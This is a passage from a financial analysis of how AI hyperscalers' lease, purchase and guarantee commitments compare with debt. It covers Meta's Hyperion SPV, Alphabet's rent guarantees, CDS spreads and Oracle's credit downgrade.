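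### How closely each contract resembles a loan

A company that issues a bond receives cash upfront and must repay it whether or not the money was well spent. The contracts in Nikkei's count differ in several ways from bonds and from one another.

| Contract | Has the company received cash? | Can it get out? | What does it receive? | Effect of discounting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bond or loan | Yes | Only by repaying or defaulting | Cash at the start | Recorded debt already excludes future interest |
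| Lease not yet commenced | No | Rarely, unless the landlord fails to deliver | Use of a building, often for 15 to 20 years | Large |
| Take-or-pay contract | No, and it may have to pay a deposit | It can refuse the goods, but still owes the minimum or a termination fee | Components or power, often over several years | Moderate, but large for long energy contracts |
| Open order | No | Often, sometimes for a fee | Equipment, usually within about a year | Small |

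The five companies have received no cash under any of these contracts. Under some supply agreements, the buyer instead pays a deposit or sets cash aside as security. Leases come closest to borrowing, because the landlord often borrows to put up the building and repays the loan from the tenant's rent. The tenant receives nothing until handover, but from then on it uses an asset that the landlord's lender paid for, much as if it had borrowed the money itself.

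A lease is also hard to leave. A tenant can't withdraw just because its plans have changed, though it generally owes no rent if the landlord never delivers the building. By contrast, a company that issues bonds to build a data center must repay its bondholders even if the contractor never finishes the work.

Under a take-or-pay contract, the buyer owes a minimum payment even if it refuses the goods. Some of these contracts, including Alphabet's energy agreements, let the buyer leave for a fee, which can be much smaller than the total in the notes. For example, a company might agree to buy $1 billion of electricity a year for 20 years, with the right to leave by paying three years' charges. The payments would total $20 billion, but the company could leave for $3 billion, so only $3 billion is as unavoidable as a loan. Companies seldom publish these fees, so outsiders can't make this adjustment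 for all of Nikkei's total.

Open orders are the least binding of these contracts, but they make up little of the total. Alphabet's March orders outside multi-year agreements came to $99.7 billion. Even if it could have canceled all of them without charge, Nikkei's total would have fallen by only 6%.

How freely a company can cut back also depends on what it is buying. Global Macro Monitor's *The $2.5 T IOU* (2026), a summary of Chris Bryant's Bloomberg column, reports that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, and Microsoft's Amy Hood both stressed that their companies can slow chip purchases if demand weakens. The long memory contracts are much harder to leave. Global Macro Monitor concludes that the companies have turned variable spending into "quasi debt". That term is reasonable for the memory contracts, but not for chip orders that a company can postpone.

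A large customer may also be able to renegotiate, since one supplier is easier to reach a deal with than thousands of bondholders, and a supplier hoping for future orders has a reason to be flexible. But the memory makers wrote their contracts to protect themselves from a downturn. If demand for AI fell, all their large customers would probably ask for relief at the same time, when granting it would hurt the suppliers most.

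Leung also argues that the buyer gets something for its money. That is a good reason not to treat the $1.65 trillion as a loss, but a weaker reason not to call it debt, since companies also buy assets with borrowed money. In the earlier example of a 15-year lease, the tenant records a liability of $10.4 billion at handover. If market rents have fallen by 30% since it signed, the space is worth only about $7.3 billion. A company that had borrowed $10.4 billion to build the same data center would face a similar loss.

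Leases, which made up half of Nikkei's total, are the most like debt because they last for many years, are hard to leave and eventually become recorded liabilities. Take-or-pay contracts can be just as binding while they last, but the buyer receives the goods, and normally pays for them, in stages. Open orders resemble ordinary purchases. The companies don't fully disclose how the purchase half of the total divides between take-or-pay contracts and open orders.

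### What the July leases were worth

The $821.4 billion of leases in the July count is undiscounted rent. Usvyatsky estimated the effect of discounting from leases that had already started. Their recorded liabilities were about 20% lower than the rent still to pay. As an illustration, she applied the same cut to the $904 billion of leases in the Journal's analysis and got about $723 billion. For Nikkei's five companies in July, it gives:

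$821.4 billion × 0.80 ≈ $657 billion

MBI Deep Dives argues that the cut should be larger. Many of the leases that have already started have only a few years left, and discounting hardly reduces the value of payments due soon. At a rate of 5%, a payment about four and a half years away loses 20% of its value. Many of the new data center leases will start in 2028 or 2029 and run for 15 to 20 years, so their average payment is roughly ten or more years away.

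The table shows what the July leases would be worth if they all started at the beginning of 2029, with equal payments at the end of each year.

| Lease length and discount rate | Cut at handover | Liability at handover | Value in mid-2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 years at 5% | 31% | $568 billion | $503 billion |
| 15 years at 6% | 35% | $532 billion | $460 billion |
| 20 years at 5% | 38% | $512 billion | $453 billion |
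| 20 years at 6% | 43% | $471 billion | $407 billion |

All four liabilities are well below $657 billion, so the newsletter's objection is correct for leases of this kind. The figures in the last column are lower still because they are also discounted for the two and a half years before handover.

But some of the leases start sooner. *Commitments and Contingencies*, Amazon's note for the end of 2025, gives actual payment dates that can be used as a check. Amazon had promised $96.4 billion under leases not yet commenced, with $34.6 billion due by the end of 2030. If the rest falls due at the 2030 rate of $6.7 billion a year, the whole amount was worth about $70 billion at a 5% discount rate. This 28% cut falls between Usvyatsky's figure and those in the table. Leases at Oracle and Microsoft probably justify a larger cut because many of them run for 15 years or more. A fair range for all the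 July leases is $400 billion to $600 billion.

Purchases need a smaller adjustment because most fall due sooner. If the average payment was three years away, the $829.2 billion in the July count was worth about $716 billion when discounted at 5%. Nikkei's $1.65 trillion would then be worth $1.1 trillion to $1.3 trillion, or a fifth to a third less.

MBI Deep Dives argues that the commitments are manageable because almost 60% of Amazon's roughly $650 billion falls due after 2030. This argument also depends on what that total includes. In the December version of the same table, Nikkei's two categories made up $181.1 billion of $439.7 billion, or 41%. Most of the rest was long-term debt and its future interest, plus about $131 billion in leases that had already started and similar financing.

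In December, about 55% of the commitments in the whole table were due after 2030, close to the 54% for Nikkei's two categories alone. The share for Nikkei's categories may have fallen since, because Amazon has added large orders for property and equipment, almost all due by the end of 2030. Late due dates reduce the yearly burden, but they also commit a company to paying for data centers long after the period for which it can forecast demand.

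### The case for Nikkei's wording

Leung's objection relies partly on accounting rules, which have been a poor guide to what companies owe. Before the FASB's current lease standard, operating leases stayed off the balance sheet even though the rent was as binding as it is now. Critics of that practice were right before the rules changed, and Nikkei could say the same of its objection to leaving out leases that have not yet started.

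Most of the $1.65 trillion is also binding. Tom's Hardware concedes the commitments are "technically not debt" but argues they behave like it, because the companies will have to pay whether or not there is demand. The leases will reach the balance sheets over the next several years, according to Moody's, as cited by Fortune.

Until then, the usual ratios of debt to equity or earnings leave the commitments out. Suppose two companies each want an identical data center in 2029. One borrows $10.4 billion and builds it, while the other signs the 15-year lease. During construction, only the first company's recorded debt rises, as it draws on the loan. The first company will own its building, but an investor who compared the two by recorded debt would badly underestimate what the second has committed to pay.

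Off-balance-sheet commitments are large across the industry. The credit news service 9fin counted $3.5 trillion of obligations at a group of hyperscalers, chip makers and satellite operators, 77% of it off their balance sheets. Discounting would reduce that share, but not enough to make it small. *AI Credit*, a study by the rating agency KBRA of Nikkei's five companies plus Nvidia and Broadcom, treats the growth of these commitments as increasingly important in judging credit. KBRA (2026) counts supply and cloud capacity agreements as well as leases, so at least one agency thinks lenders should consider more than leases.

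Cash flow measures have a similar weakness. In an analysis that the National Law Review published in abridged form, Usvyatsky's newsletter, Deep Quarry, warned that these measures become less useful when outsiders finance projects over several years. Her objection to the word "hidden" is therefore compatible with Nikkei's main concern, that the usual figures give investors an incomplete picture.

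These arguments are convincing for leases and for long contracts with high minimum payments. They don't justify calling every chip order debt, or adding undiscounted rent to purchases and comparing the sum with $1.35 trillion of total liabilities. A better measure of debt would add the present value of the July leases to the companies' borrowings:

$430 billion + $400 billion to $600 billion ≈ $830 billion to $1,030 billion

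This is about twice what the companies had borrowed, before adding leases that had already started. Purchases are better compared with the cash available each year to pay for them, because a company that pays for its servers on delivery never owes long-term debt for them.

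## Single deals: Meta's Hyperion data center and the guarantees outside the count

Leases and purchase contracts leave out most of the financing for Hyperion, Meta's large data center in Louisiana, so a total built from them is incomplete. Meta reports about $12.3 billion of rent for the campus, but an outside financing vehicle borrowed $27.3 billion to build it. Meta has also promised to cover part of the loss if it leaves and the campus has fallen in value.

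### How the Hyperion deal works

In October 2025, Meta formed a joint venture with funds managed by the investment firm Blue Owl Capital instead of selling bonds and building the campus itself. The funds own 80% of the venture and Meta owns 20%, according to Meta's announcement. An SPV called Beignet Investor sold the $27.3 billion of bonds to the asset manager PIMCO and other investors. The venture is building the campus and will rent it to Meta from 2029. Each building has a four-year lease, which Meta can renew for up to 20 years in total.

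A four-year lease is short for a data center. US data center leases have usually lasted 10 to 15 years, but technology companies now want terms that match the life of their computing equipment, as Moody's explained in *Hyperscalers' reported AI-related lease commitments may understate economic risk* (2026). The main components of that equipment last four to six years. A tenant that renews will probably also have to buy new chips, which makes renewal a much larger investment than the rent alone.

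The initial lease provides $12.3 billion of rent, which is 45% of what the SPV borrowed, not counting interest, so it could not repay the bonds by itself. Meta therefore added a residual value guarantee, which covers the first 16 years of operations. If Meta ends a lease or doesn't renew it, and the campus is worth less than an agreed threshold, Meta pays the difference, subject to some further conditions. The threshold starts at about $28 billion, slightly more than the bonds, and falls over time.

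Meta hasn't published the later thresholds. Suppose the threshold has fallen to $24 billion by 2033, when the first leases end:

| Meta's decision in 2033 | Market value of the campus | Payment under the guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| Renew all the leases | Any | None, but Meta keeps paying rent |
| Leave | $30 billion | None |
| Leave | $18 billion | $6 billion |
| Leave | $10 billion | $14 billion |

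In the last case, leaving would cost Meta more than the $12.3 billion it would pay for another four years at the same rent. Meta would probably stay, since it would at least have the use of the buildings. The guarantee therefore makes leaving most expensive when data centers have lost the most value, which is also when a tenant is most likely to want to leave.

Bond investors rely on the tenant's guarantee. The law firm Clifford Chance (2026), which advised on the Hyperion deal, lists Hyperion and an Oracle-backed campus in Michigan among the projects whose bonds track the tenant's credit. In these deals, a company with a good credit rating rents the whole site and supports the rent with a residual value guarantee or a direct guarantee of the lease.

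### Why Meta records neither the bonds nor the guarantee

Consolidation requires both power over the venture and a significant share of its gains or losses. Meta clearly has a lot to lose, since it puts its maximum exposure at $45.95 billion. The initial rent and the starting threshold of the guarantee account for about $40.3 billion of that, and the other $5.6 billion probably includes Meta's investment in the venture.

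So the decision depends on the other condition, power. Meta states in its annual report for 2025 that "we do not have the power to direct the activities" with the greatest effect on the venture's performance, so it leaves the venture and its bonds off its balance sheet.

Meta's auditor, EY, accepted this conclusion and gave the accounts an unqualified opinion. But it listed the decision as a critical audit matter, a category for material questions that require difficult judgments. IFR's *Hyperion irony* (2026) reports that EY found the question "especially challenging due to the significant judgment required". EY had to assess which activities matter most to the venture and whether Meta directs them.

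Commentators disagree about what EY's flag means. IFR, a capital markets magazine, takes it as a sign of a borderline call and a warning to investors. *Beyond the hype*, in Olga Usvyatsky's newsletter Deep Quarry, replies that nothing in the auditing standard links critical audit matters with questionable accounting, and that most of these matters only mark areas that are complex and hard to audit. Deep Quarry is right about the flag's general meaning, but IFR has a point about this case because the judgment decides whether $27.3 billion of bonds appears in Meta's accounts.

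The guarantee stays off the balance sheet for a different reason. A company normally records a guarantee at its fair value when it gives one, but US rules make an exception for a residual value guarantee inside a lease. The tenant records a liability only if a payment is probable. Meta owes money only if it leaves and the campus is worth less than the threshold. At the end of 2025, Meta judged that payments were not probable and recorded no liability.

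A tenant includes rent from a renewal period only if it is "reasonably certain" to renew, which Moody's takes to mean a likelihood above 70%. A company that sees a 60% chance of renewing can therefore leave out the later rent. Because it sees only a 40% chance of leaving, it can also treat a payment under the guarantee as improbable and leave that out. Yet it will have to pay one or the other unless it leaves while the campus is still worth more than the threshold.

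The effect on Meta's balance sheet in 2029 could be large. The initial rent averages about $3.1 billion a year. With year-end payments and a 5% discount rate, the liability for four years would be about $10.9 billion. If Meta were reasonably certain to stay for 20 years at the same rent, the liability would be about $38.4 billion. Rent in the renewal periods could differ, but the choice of lease term would still affect the liability far more than the discount rate.

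### Moody's objections and Meta's defense

David Gonzales, who co-wrote the Moody's report, told IFR that the accounting was "not in line with the expected economics of this transaction" (*Moody's opinion threatens to derail off-balance-sheet data centre deals*, 2026). He did not accuse Meta of breaking the rules. Moody's thinks companies can justifiably say that they aren't reasonably certain to renew, because the decision is years away and depends on how AI develops. It also thinks companies can reasonably value such a guarantee at or near zero before the tenant takes over the building.

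Moody's objects to what companies can leave out of later reports. A company doesn't have to publish an updated estimate of the expected payout as long as it considers the end of the lease improbable, so the campus could lose half its value without any change in the liability. Moody's wants companies to report changes in the expected payout, since an increase would be an early warning. It is also prepared to add its own estimate of the likely rent or guarantee payments to a company's debt when it assesses credit.

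The rating agency S&P reached a different conclusion in October 2025, when Beignet Investor hired it to assess the deal. S&P acknowledged that the site's importance to Meta's business would normally be a reason to treat the debt as Meta's, but decided that Meta's freedom to leave was reason enough not to, IFR reports. It also gave the guarantee a value of zero, because an outside appraiser had valued the campus well above the threshold.

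S&P's reasoning is weaker on the guarantee than on the lease. An appraisal made while Meta is committed to the campus is weak evidence of its value after Meta leaves. If Meta left because demand for AI had collapsed, few other companies would want a site of this size, and its value would fall too. S&P did say it would keep watching the gap and might change its treatment.

In its announcement, Meta said the four-year terms and renewal options gave it "long-term strategic flexibility", and it presented the guarantee as a cost-efficient way to balance that freedom. This argument has some force. In 2033, Meta could leave a campus it no longer needed, and it would owe nothing if data centers were still in demand. A company that had borrowed $27.3 billion would still have to repay the debt, although it would own the campus and could sell it. But because of the guarantee, Meta could not leave cheaply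 in a downturn.

"Cost-efficient" is harder to defend if the alternative is ordinary Meta bonds. The SPV paid more than Meta usually pays to borrow, and the price of its bonds rose by about 10 points when trading began, according to IFR. That suggests investors would have accepted a lower interest rate. Meta will bear the cost through its rent. If the SPV pays one percentage point more than Meta would have, and the whole debt stays outstanding from 2025 until 2049, when the last possible lease year ends, the extra financing cost is about $6.5 billion:

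$27.3 billion × 1% × 24 years ≈ $6.5 billion

The one-point premium is an assumption, but it fits the jump in price, because when the price of a bond this long rises 10 points, its yield falls by very roughly one percentage point. The $6.5 billion is probably somewhat high, because repaying part of the debt earlier would reduce the interest. It is also spread over 24 years, so at a 6% discount rate it is worth about $3.4 billion today.

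IFR finds the deal puzzling because Meta doesn't seem short of borrowing capacity. A technology analyst at a large bank told the magazine that companies use such structures simply to keep construction costs off their balance sheets. Meta cites flexibility as a reason, and both explanations could be true.

### What Nikkei's count includes from Hyperion

Nikkei's count includes only the initial rent for Hyperion, which is $12.3 billion. That rent is part of the $182.9 billion of leases that Meta had signed but not started in March 2026.

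| Part of the deal | Amount | In the rebuilt $1.65 trillion? |
|---|---|---|
| Rent for the first four years | $12.3 billion | Yes |
| Rent if Meta renews for another 16 years | About $49 billion at the same rent | No |
| Bonds sold by the SPV | $27.3 billion | No |
| Residual value guarantee | Up to about $28 billion at the start | No |

Adding up the whole column would overstate the burden, because the rent and the guarantee both serve to repay the bonds, and the total would count the same buildings several times. Renewing the lease also reduces what Meta could owe under the guarantee, because the threshold falls each year.

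A simple correction, replacing the $12.3 billion of rent with the $27.3 billion of bonds, adds $15 billion to Nikkei's count. That is about 4% of Meta's total and less than 1% of the five-company total. The omission is serious for anyone studying the Hyperion campus, but it has little effect on the $1.65 trillion estimate.

Hyperion also shows that some coverage was wrong to trace the $1.65 trillion to SPVs. The count excludes the debt of Hyperion's SPV, and it would take 60 SPVs with as much debt to reach that amount.

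The undercount would be larger if many other leases were like Hyperion's. IFR reports that other recent deals also combine short terms with a pledge to compensate the landlord. But Meta's July leases and Oracle's leases run for 15 to 20 years, and the notes already include their rent for the full term. A long lease therefore adds far more to the count than a short lease with a guarantee, even when the tenant is likely to stay just as long.

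### Alphabet's guarantees of other companies' rent

Nikkei Asia's estimate leaves out Alphabet's guarantees of rent that other companies owe on data centers. Alphabet makes these guarantees mostly to help sell its own AI chips, the TPUs.

In a typical deal, a developer, often a former cryptocurrency miner such as Hut 8 or TeraWulf, builds the data center. Fluidstack, a cloud start-up, leases it and fills it with TPUs, then rents the computing power to the AI company Anthropic. 张 describes this chain in *谷歌表外担保规模9个月涨6倍至438亿美元，用“财务兜底”换TPU芯片订单*, an article based partly on reporting by The Information. Lenders might hesitate to finance a building for a young tenant, so Alphabet promises to cover the lease if the tenant defaults. The developer can then borrow more cheaply.

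MediaPost's *Google To Guarantee Billions For Anthropic's Lease Of Data Centers* (2026) reports that a group of banks led by Morgan Stanley would lend $15 billion to the Texas developer Nexus Data Centers, and that Google would guarantee Anthropic's lease payments.

The guarantees have grown quickly:

| End of month | Maximum payments under signed rent guarantees |
|---|---|
| September 2025 | $6.5 billion |
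| December 2025 | $16.9 billion |
| June 2026 | $43.8 billion |
| September 2026 | $48.0 billion |

The first figure comes from Dina (2026), *Google now guarantees $44bn of other people's rent*, the next two from Alphabet's June filing, and the latest from Sean (2026), *Alphabet's data center backstops nearly triple to $48B*. By September, Alphabet had promised another $27.7 billion of rent guarantees that it had not yet signed. A separate set of guarantees, mainly for power equipment with long delivery times, had tripled from $7.6 billion in June to $22.8 billion. Together with the $48 billion, these amounts total $98.5 billion, of which only $70.8 billion was already signed.

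These are maximum amounts, and Alphabet pays only if a tenant defaults. In that case, it can take over the lease and either use the building or sublet it. The guarantees last up to 15 years and shrink as tenants pay their rent. Alphabet can also end some of them early by making a payment, which cash or shares from the other parties may partly offset.

Unlike Meta, Alphabet has to record its guarantees at fair value, because they cover other companies' leases and it accounts for them as derivatives. The liability on its balance sheet was $815 million in June, or 1.9% of the maximum guaranteed amount, up from $69 million, or 0.4%, six months earlier. The liability grew almost twelvefold while the guaranteed amount grew 2.6 times.

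In the same filing, Alphabet reported a loss of only $77 million on these guarantees in the first half of 2026. Most of the $746 million increase therefore probably came from new guarantees, which Alphabet recorded when it signed them, rather than from higher expected defaults on the old ones.

The fair value is a probability-weighted estimate, so it can be accurate on average and still be far below the cost of a bad year. Anthropic is the final customer in many of the deals. If it ran into trouble, several tenants might default at about the same time, and Alphabet would lose sales of chips and computing power just as it took on their rent. Alphabet could probably use some of the space itself. But taking over everything it had guaranteed by September would have added as much as $48.0 billion, or 37%, to the $130.5 billion of rent on its own leases that had not yet started.

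Alphabet's executives consider the trade worthwhile. 张 writes that, according to two people with knowledge of the decisions who spoke to The Information, Google's internal calculations put revenue from selling TPUs far above what it would owe under the guarantees. The signed guarantees covered about ten projects with 2.4 gigawatts of capacity. None of the projects was finished when that article appeared, so the guarantees had not yet taken effect, and it is too early to test Google's calculation against actual defaults.

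Nikkei's count excludes these guarantees, which is reasonable because Alphabet expects to pay only a small part of the maximum. It is better to list them separately, with their fair value beside the maximum, than to add them to contracts that Alphabet expects to pay in full.

### The venture with Blackstone

Of the $27.7 billion in unsigned guarantees, $10.0 billion is for Crux AI, a company that Alphabet set up with the investment firm Blackstone. Blackstone (2026) announced the venture in May. Crux AI will rent out computing power on Google's TPUs, so customers can use the chips without going through Google Cloud. Blackstone committed an initial $5 billion of equity, and the venture aims to have 500 megawatts of capacity running in 2027.

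Blackstone was to hold the majority stake, and the investment would reach $25 billion including borrowed money, according to SiliconANGLE's *Google, Blackstone launch AI infrastructure joint venture* (2026). Crux launched in September with a $22 billion loan. By the end of November it had asked its banks to raise the loan to as much as $29 billion, more than the entire planned investment, according to Faisal's *Blackstone-Backed Crux AI Seeks to Raise Its Google TPU Loan* (2026). At that size, Crux would have almost $6 of debt for every dollar of its $5 billion in equity. The chips and Crux's customer contracts secure the loan.

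Meta may be one of those customers. *Meta Nears Deal to Lease 375MW of Google TPUs* (Faisal, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that Meta was close to renting about 375 megawatts from Crux for five years, for tens of billions of dollars. That would be three-quarters of the capacity Crux plans for 2027. The two companies were still negotiating in early December.

If they sign, the same computing project will create several obligations. Meta will report a commitment to pay Crux, Crux will owe its banks for the chips, and Alphabet may guarantee some of Crux's data center rent. A count of the five companies' leases and purchases would include Meta's commitment but miss Crux's loan and Alphabet's guarantee. Adding all three would count some of the same money twice, because Crux would use Meta's payments to cover both the loan and the rent.

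### The Enron comparison

Hyperion has drawn more comparisons to Enron than any other AI data center. Critics liken the joint venture to the structures behind Enron's collapse, according to *Uh-Oh! Is Meta Platforms Following in Enron’s Footsteps?* (Duprey, 2026). The comparison is partly accurate, because both companies used a separate entity that borrowed money, backed that entity with promises of their own, and left the debt off their balance sheets.

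Enron also concealed what it stood to lose and reported profits it had not earned. Its chief financial officer ran some of the partnerships that traded with the company, and Enron's own shares backed deals that were supposed to protect it from losses. Under the rules of the time, a company could leave such an entity out of its accounts if independent investors supplied as little as 3% of the capital and had control. Some of Enron's entities did not meet those conditions. When Enron corrected its accounts in November 2001, it erased nearly $600 million of past profits. It filed for bankruptcy less than a month later.

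The rules are now stricter. The FASB replaced the 3% test in 2003 and introduced the current two-part test in 2009. A company that has a stake in such an entity but doesn't consolidate it must also disclose its maximum exposure to it. After Enron, Congress created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, an independent regulator for auditors, whose standards require them to report critical audit matters. IFR points out that EY's flag on Hyperion resulted from those reforms.

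Meta has disclosed most of what Enron hid. Its filings give the initial rent, the start date, the renewal options, the size of the guarantee and its maximum exposure of $45.95 billion. The bond buyers knew they were lending to an SPV supported by Meta's rent and guarantee. Blue Owl's funds own 80% of the venture, far more than the old 3% minimum. There is no sign that Meta used the deal to report false profits. Alphabet publishes the maximum and the fair value of its guarantees, and changes in the fair value affect its reported profit.

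The disclosures still have gaps. Alphabet doesn't name the developers or tenants it covers, so investors can't tell how much of the exposure depends on Anthropic. Meta doesn't have to publish updated estimates of what its guarantee might cost. These omissions make the risk harder to judge, but both companies do disclose that the obligations exist.

Whether a tenant must consolidate a venture like Hyperion depends on judgment. IFR doubts that other companies can rely on Hyperion as a template, because another auditor might decide that the tenant does have power over the venture. If Meta had had to consolidate the SPV's debt, its $83.7 billion of long-term debt in June would have been about a third higher, but its cash payments for Hyperion would have been the same.

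## What bond prices and credit ratings say

The five companies' bondholders lose money if rent and supply bills leave a company unable to repay its debts, so they have good reason to read the notes to the accounts. In the summer of 2026, they demanded much higher returns from Oracle than is usual for its credit rating, but showed little concern about the other four. By October, the cost of insuring Alphabet's, Amazon's and Meta's debt had also reached record highs, though still far below Oracle's.

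### The cost of default insurance

A credit default swap (CDS) works as insurance against a company's default. The buyer pays a yearly premium, called the spread, and the seller covers the loss if the company fails to pay its debts. At a spread of 100 basis points, insuring $100 of bonds costs $1 a year.

The spread also gives a rough probability of default. Traders often assume that bondholders would recover 40% of their money, so the seller would have to cover the other 60%. Oracle's spread was 212 basis points in late July, according to Axios' *The growing jitters over hyperscaler debt* (2026), which implies:

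2.12% ÷ 0.6 ≈ 3.5% a year, or about 16% over five years

The true odds are probably lower, because sellers also charge for taking the risk.

| Company and date | Five-year CDS spread | Implied chance of default within five years |
|---|---|---|
| Oracle, mid-2025 | Below 50 basis points | About 4% or less |
| Oracle, late July 2026 | 212 basis points | 16% |
| Oracle, mid-October 2026 | 288 basis points | 22% |
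| Oracle's large competitors, early August 2026 | About 80 basis points | 6% |
| CoreWeave, mid-October 2026 | Over 1,000 basis points | 60% or more |

The October spreads come from Reuters' *Cost of AI default insurance spikes as data centre confidence wobbles* (2026). The figure for Oracle's competitors comes from Ranganathan's Reuters analysis, *Oracle Corp goes for high-stakes ratings gamble in AI strategy*. CoreWeave, a smaller company that rents out computing power for AI, is not in Nikkei's count but is an example of severe distress. Its five-year bond yielded 15% in October, up from 10% in July, according to The Economist, quoted in Econbrowser's *Insurance for AI Hyperscaler Debt, et al* (2026).

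CDS prices call for some caution because few dealers trade these contracts and a few large orders can move the price. Treasury & Risk (2026) reported that only one dealer quoted a price for Alphabet in July 2025 and six did at the end of that year. Buyers also may not be pessimistic about the companies. The venture capitalist Paul Kedrosky said in Axios' *How to monitor tech debt that could fuel an AI bubble* (2025) that investors were hedging "so they can buy more" AI-linked debt.

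### Lebowitz's case that the problem is Oracle

Michael Lebowitz, a portfolio manager who writes for Real Investment Advice, published two articles on the subject in August. The earlier one, Advisor Perspectives' *Is There Really Carnage in Hyperscaler Credit?* (2026), responds to a chart that an analyst posted on X as evidence of "carnage". The chart showed a basket of credit default swaps on the five companies rising from 115 to 162 basis points in a few months.

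Lebowitz attributes most of the increase to Oracle, whose spread had risen from below 50 basis points to about 200 in a year. He trusts bond prices more than CDS, so he compares the companies' credit spreads, the extra yield their bonds pay over US Treasury bonds of similar maturity. Since the start of 2025, the other four companies' spreads had stayed roughly flat, at or below the average for AA-rated bonds. An Oracle bond due in February 2031 yielded 6.23%, about 180 basis points more than Treasuries, a spread typical of companies rated BB, which is below investment grade ("junk").

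The basket itself supports his reading. With Oracle at 200 basis points and the others at about 80, a simple average would be:

(200 + 4 × 80) ÷ 5 = 104 basis points

The basket can reach 162 only if it gives Oracle much more than a fifth of the weight or uses contracts other than the usual five-year ones, so it is a poor guide to the typical company in the group.

Some coverage exaggerates the gap in bond yields. Ranganathan contrasts yields of 7% to 8% at Oracle with 2.5% to 3.5% at Alphabet and Amazon. But the five-year Treasury yield is about 4.4% in Lebowitz's figures, and Alphabet would not normally borrow dollars more cheaply than the US government. The low figures probably come from bonds in other currencies or from interest rates that the companies fixed years ago.

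### Debt ratios with the commitments added

Lebowitz wrote his second article after a reader sent him Nikkei's estimate. He added the commitments to each company's debt and divided by its equity:

| Company | Debt ÷ equity | Debt and commitments ÷ equity |
|---|---|---|
| Alphabet | 0.18 | About 1 |
| Microsoft | 0.30 | About 1 |
| Meta | 0.36 | 2.08 |
| Amazon | 0.51 | About 1 |
| Oracle | Near 4 | Over 10 |

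For comparison, Real Investment Advice gives a recent average of 0.75 to 0.95 for the S&P 500, without off-balance-sheet commitments.

The $140 billion figure in the article's text counts total liabilities as debt, but Meta's ratios don't. Oracle's borrowings were three times its equity, so Lebowitz's "near 4x" probably also includes leases that have started.

The ratios share a weakness with Nikkei's comparison, because they add undiscounted rent and undelivered goods to money already borrowed. If the leases were worth half to three-quarters of the total rent and purchases didn't count as debt, Meta's ratio would be 0.7 to 0.9, close to the S&P 500 average, and Oracle's would be 6 to 7.5. Lebowitz's method greatly overstates Meta's debt burden, but his conclusion about Oracle holds either way.

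His July figures are also out of date. Alphabet's commitments were 2.6 times as large by September, so the same method would give the company a ratio of roughly 2.

### Oracle's downgrade

Rating agencies judge how likely a company is to repay its debts. S&P's scale runs down from AAA, and BBB- is its lowest investment-grade rating. Moody's uses different labels, and its Baa2 is equivalent to S&P's BBB.

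| Company | S&P rating and outlook | Moody's rating and outlook |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | AAA, stable | Aaa, stable |
| Alphabet | AA+, stable | Aa2, stable |
| Amazon | AA, stable | A1, positive |
| Meta | AA-, stable | Aa3, stable |
| Oracle | BBB-, stable | Baa2, negative |

Lebowitz listed the same ratings for the first four companies in early August, but their outlooks are older. S&P's appeared before July in The DESK's *Hyperscaler spending rings credit alarm bells*, and Moody's date from its February report on leases.

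S&P cut Oracle's credit rating from BBB to BBB- on 9 July, twelve days before Nikkei's article. Reuters confirmed the cut, and Caixin's *标普下调甲骨文长期发行人信用评级至BBB-* (2026) reported it the next day. S&P cited rising capital needs, an uncertain path to profit, a fast-changing industry and heavy dependence on a few customers.

PPC Land reports the figures behind the decision. S&P had expected Oracle to spend $60 billion on capital projects in fiscal 2027, but the company planned to spend $90 billion to $95 billion. S&P also raised its forecast of that year's cash shortfall from $24 billion to nearly $42 billion and admitted that it had "underestimated the scale of the investments required".

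S&P was particularly concerned about OpenAI, which it said accounted for roughly half of Oracle's $638 billion backlog, or about $320 billion. Oracle would still owe its landlords if OpenAI couldn't pay. Rating agencies sometimes receive information that companies don't publish, so S&P's estimate may be more reliable than similar figures in the press.

Oracle has little room before another downgrade. S&P measures leverage as debt divided by EBITDA, which is yearly earnings before interest, tax, depreciation and amortization. Its analyst Andrew Chang expected Oracle's ratio to peak at 4.4, and S&P could downgrade the company if the ratio stayed above 4.5. With Oracle's fiscal 2026 EBITDA at about $30 billion, that difference of 0.1 equals only about $3 billion of debt. S&P could also downgrade Oracle if it stopped expecting the company to have positive free cash flow by fiscal 2029.

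If Oracle's credit rating fell to junk, the company would face more than higher interest rates on new bonds. Ranganathan reports that a $10 billion credit line and $14 billion of debt for a Michigan data center have terms tied to Oracle's rating. Oracle has warned that a downgrade could also affect the terms of its data center leases.

Commentators disagree about whether S&P downgraded Oracle far enough. *S&P kept Oracle investment grade. Its own numbers don't support that call* (Koharki, 2026) argues that it did not. Bond prices supported his view. By July, yields on Oracle's ten-year bonds were already closer to junk than to investment grade, according to The Next Web's *Oracle is one notch above junk after S&P downgrade*.

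Moody's has been more patient. On 2 November it kept Oracle at Baa2 with a negative outlook, as Eastmoney's *穆迪确认甲骨文“Baa2”高级无担保债务评级 维持负面展望* (2026) reported. It gave the same rating to $10 billion of notes that Oracle planned to sell. Oracle had earlier said it didn't expect to issue more debt in calendar 2026, so the planned sale suggests it needed money sooner than it had thought.

### Do the agencies count leases that have not started?

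Moody's adds a lease to a company's debt when the lease begins. Until then, it discusses the lease in its analysis but leaves it out of its main debt figure. It expects that figure to rise materially over the next few years as the data centers open, though by less than the undiscounted rent. Moody's also warns that leasing reduces a company's flexibility, because a tenant can't sell the building or pledge it as collateral.

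Moody's makes its own estimates for guarantees like Meta's on Hyperion. It also adds guarantees that a company already records at fair value, as Alphabet does, if the recorded amount is material.

S&P's approach is harder to establish. PPC Land reports that it added $260 billion of leases and $13 billion of purchase obligations to Oracle's debt. Those two amounts match the Oracle row of the rebuilt Nikkei count, but S&P's leverage figures can't include them in full:

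($129.5 billion + $273 billion) ÷ $30 billion ≈ 13

S&P's own ratio for May was 3.6. Oracle would need EBITDA of almost $90 billion, more than its fiscal 2026 revenue, for a ratio of 4.5 to include all $273 billion. S&P probably considers the total when it sets the rating and adds leases to its debt forecast only as they start.

The DESK reports that S&P adjusts the companies' debt for some obligations that "behave like debt" and assesses guarantees case by case. So Lebowitz is not quite right that the agencies rate these companies on their reported balance sheets. But he is right to watch for a change in the agencies' methods, since including every lease at signing would immediately raise debt ratios.

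Neither agency appears to have made that change since July. S&P Global Ratings' *AI Infrastructure Investment To Exceed $1.3 Trillion By 2027*, published in late August 2026, still lists the treatment of contractual commitments among the "key areas being monitored". KBRA, a smaller agency, recommends analyzing debt-like obligations, operating commitments and conditional support separately, but it found that six of the seven AI companies it studied had lease-adjusted leverage below 1.5.

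### Borrowing and prices since July

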